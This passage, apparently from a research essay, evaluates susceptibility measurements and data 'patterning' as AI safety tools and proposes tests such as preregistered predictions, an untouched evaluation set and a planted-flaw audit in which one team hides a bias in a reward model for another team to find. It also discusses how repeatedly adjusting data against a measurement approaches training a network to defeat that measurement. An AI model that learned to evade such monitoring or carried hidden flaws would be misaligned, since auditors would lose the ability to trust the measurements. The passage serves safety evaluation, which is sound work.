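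Calculating the weights also favours examples that look helpful only because of estimation error. If the estimated susceptibilities for a single observable contain as much noise as signal, the sum of squares of the estimated row is about twice the true one, so the computed weights produce only about half the predicted change. Researchers who multiply the weights by the estimated matrix will get exactly the predicted change, but they would see the shortfall if they used a second, independent set of posterior samples.

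Online patterning would be riskier than the one-off form because adjusting the data after every measurement, thousands of times in a run, would come much closer to training the network against the measurement. Changing the data instead of the loss therefore reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Developers could reserve some observables for auditing, but an observable that responds to the data in nearly the same way as the target would add little independent evidence.

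### The missing theory

Wang and Murfet acknowledge that real interventions are larger than the theory allows, as do Wang and colleagues. This suggests that a safety argument would need a bound on the resulting error. In the four-draw example that introduced susceptibilities, the linear formula was wrong by 0.24 for the larger change in the data.

For any smooth response, the error is at most half the square of the step times the largest second derivative along the path, which is 0.38 in this example. But the second derivative is zero at the starting point, so a researcher who measured it only there would have expected almost no error. A useful bound has to cover the whole path from the old data to the new, but the draws come only from the start of that path.

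Researchers can do a partial check with existing draws by recomputing the draws' probabilities exactly instead of relying on the slope. This works as long as many draws keep a fair share of the probability. If the logarithms of the reweighting factors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, 400 draws are equivalent to about 147 equally weighted ones. With a standard deviation of 2, they are equivalent to about 7. This check would probably have failed in the reward-model experiment, because the requested changes were far larger than the typical fluctuations of the local posterior.

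Safety use would also require a theory of when gradient training follows the posterior's response. Elliott and colleagues call the relationship between training and the posterior an open problem for reinforcement learning too. The theory may stop short of a full proof. Resolution seeks guarantees that hold under stated assumptions about training, rather than a proof of asymptotic safety guarantees for neural networks. It also aims to bring practice as close to those assumptions as possible.

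If a guarantee for patterning assumed that training follows the predicted response, researchers would have to test that assumption directly. They could adapt Truong's design and train two copies of a checkpoint on the same batches in the same order. For one copy, they would weight some examples slightly more for a few hundred steps. They could then compare the difference in the observable with the susceptibility's prediction, over several batch orders and at several points in training. Truong changed weight decay, not the data, so this experiment remains to be done. Truong's repeated runs agreed less well at longer horizons, which suggests that predictions about effects many steps later will be less reliable.

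Finally, safety use would require a link from observables to behaviour on new inputs. In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) supply part of this link for noisy Turing machines by proving that symmetries and separate processing paths in a machine's algorithm are reflected in its susceptibility matrix.

They also computed the matrices of 38,019 simple machines that all gave the right answers on a finite set of test strings. Machines that sent accepted and rejected strings through separate internal states formed a large cluster of their own. This is encouraging because checking their answers on those strings could not have told the machines apart.

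The proof starts from the algorithm and derives features of the matrix, but a developer would have to infer the algorithm from the matrix, and other algorithms might produce the same features. A safety argument would need a proof of the converse, at least for some class of networks, and then a proof that every algorithm compatible with the measurements behaves acceptably on the inputs that matter.

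### Larger models

These methods would also have to work on the models that developers worry about. *Towards Spectroscopy* found groups of tokens in a model with 14 million weights, and the groups stayed coherent when tested with susceptibilities from models of up to 1.4 billion weights. The paper leaves open whether the analysis extends to frontier systems.

Wang and Murfet expect that measuring susceptibilities will take less computation relative to training as models grow. If developers enlarge the dataset in proportion to the model, a model ten times larger takes about 100 times as much computation to train, while measuring susceptibilities on a fixed set of examples takes only ten times as much. This helps monitoring more than patterning, because giving every training example its own weight means measuring ten times as many examples too, and the ratio would then stay roughly the same.

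### Tests that would count

Some of the necessary tests are based on limitations the researchers report or checks they already make. The tests marked "inferred" are based on gaps in the published experiments.

| Test | Basis | Closest existing work |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions recorded in advance | Inferred, following Truong's practice | Wang and Murfet predicted directions, one of them wrongly for the LLC |
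| An untouched evaluation set | A limitation reported by Wang and colleagues | RewardBench 2, which they consulted when choosing settings |
| A model with a known planted flaw | Inferred | The bracket and cheese tasks, where the researchers knew the competing solutions |
| Checks for side effects | Existing practice of Wang and Murfet and Wang and colleagues | Comparisons of loss, benchmark scores and other susceptibilities |
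| Persistence through later training | Inferred | No published test found |
| Independent replication | Inferred | No published replication found |

Truong used five pilot groups of runs to fix the choice of checkpoints, the outcome and the horizon, then tested the reliability of the response on ten new groups. Researchers could do the same in a patterning study and predict the size of each change as well as its direction. They might predict, for example, that accuracy on Hard will rise by 8 to 12 points, that accuracy on Easy will fall by no more than 5 points and that no subject will lose more than 2. Such a prediction can fail in many ways, so its success would be much better evidence than a correct prediction of direction alone.

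Somebody outside the team should write the evaluation prompts, keep them private and score the final model on them once. These prompts should also be of a different kind from those that define the target, since a change that works only for the way one benchmark varies style is of little use for safety.

A planted flaw would test the whole procedure, including the choice of target. One team would train a reward model to favour, say, answers that cite a particular fictitious institute, and hand it over with its training data. A second team, told only that there may be a flaw, would have to find it, specify a target and retrain. The first team would then test the result on prompts that the second had never seen. The test should be repeated with several models, some without a flaw, to measure how often the method leads the second team to report a flaw that isn't there. With ten models, random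 guesses would classify them all correctly about once in a thousand attempts.

Checks for side effects have so far covered things the researchers already knew how to measure. Detecting rare failures also requires large samples. If retraining introduces a fault that appears in one prompt in 1,000, a test with 1,000 random prompts will miss it 37 per cent of the time, and a test with 3,000 will miss it 5 per cent of the time. More random prompts will hardly help to find a fault that appears only under special conditions, so testers would have to search for those conditions deliberately.

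It matters whether an intervention's effect persists, because developers rarely stop training at the point where they intervene. A Bayesian posterior depends on all the data but not on its order, so if a network sees 10,000 reweighted examples and then 990,000 ordinary ones, the reweighting applies to only 1 per cent of the data and should have little effect on the posterior. The short interventions that Wang and Murfet suggest could still work if gradient training stays near the solution it was pushed towards, but they would then rely on gradient training behaving differently from the full posterior. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a patterned model further on the original data and another on unrelated data, and tracking the behaviour in both.

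The small experiments are practical to replicate now because the bracket networks take little computation to train. Another group could also add the control that the original experiment lacked, strings with no susceptibility gap. The reward-model experiment is harder to repeat because sampling takes much more computation. An outside group that had the computed weights could repeat the retraining and evaluation with far less computation, but only a new sampling run would test the measurements themselves.
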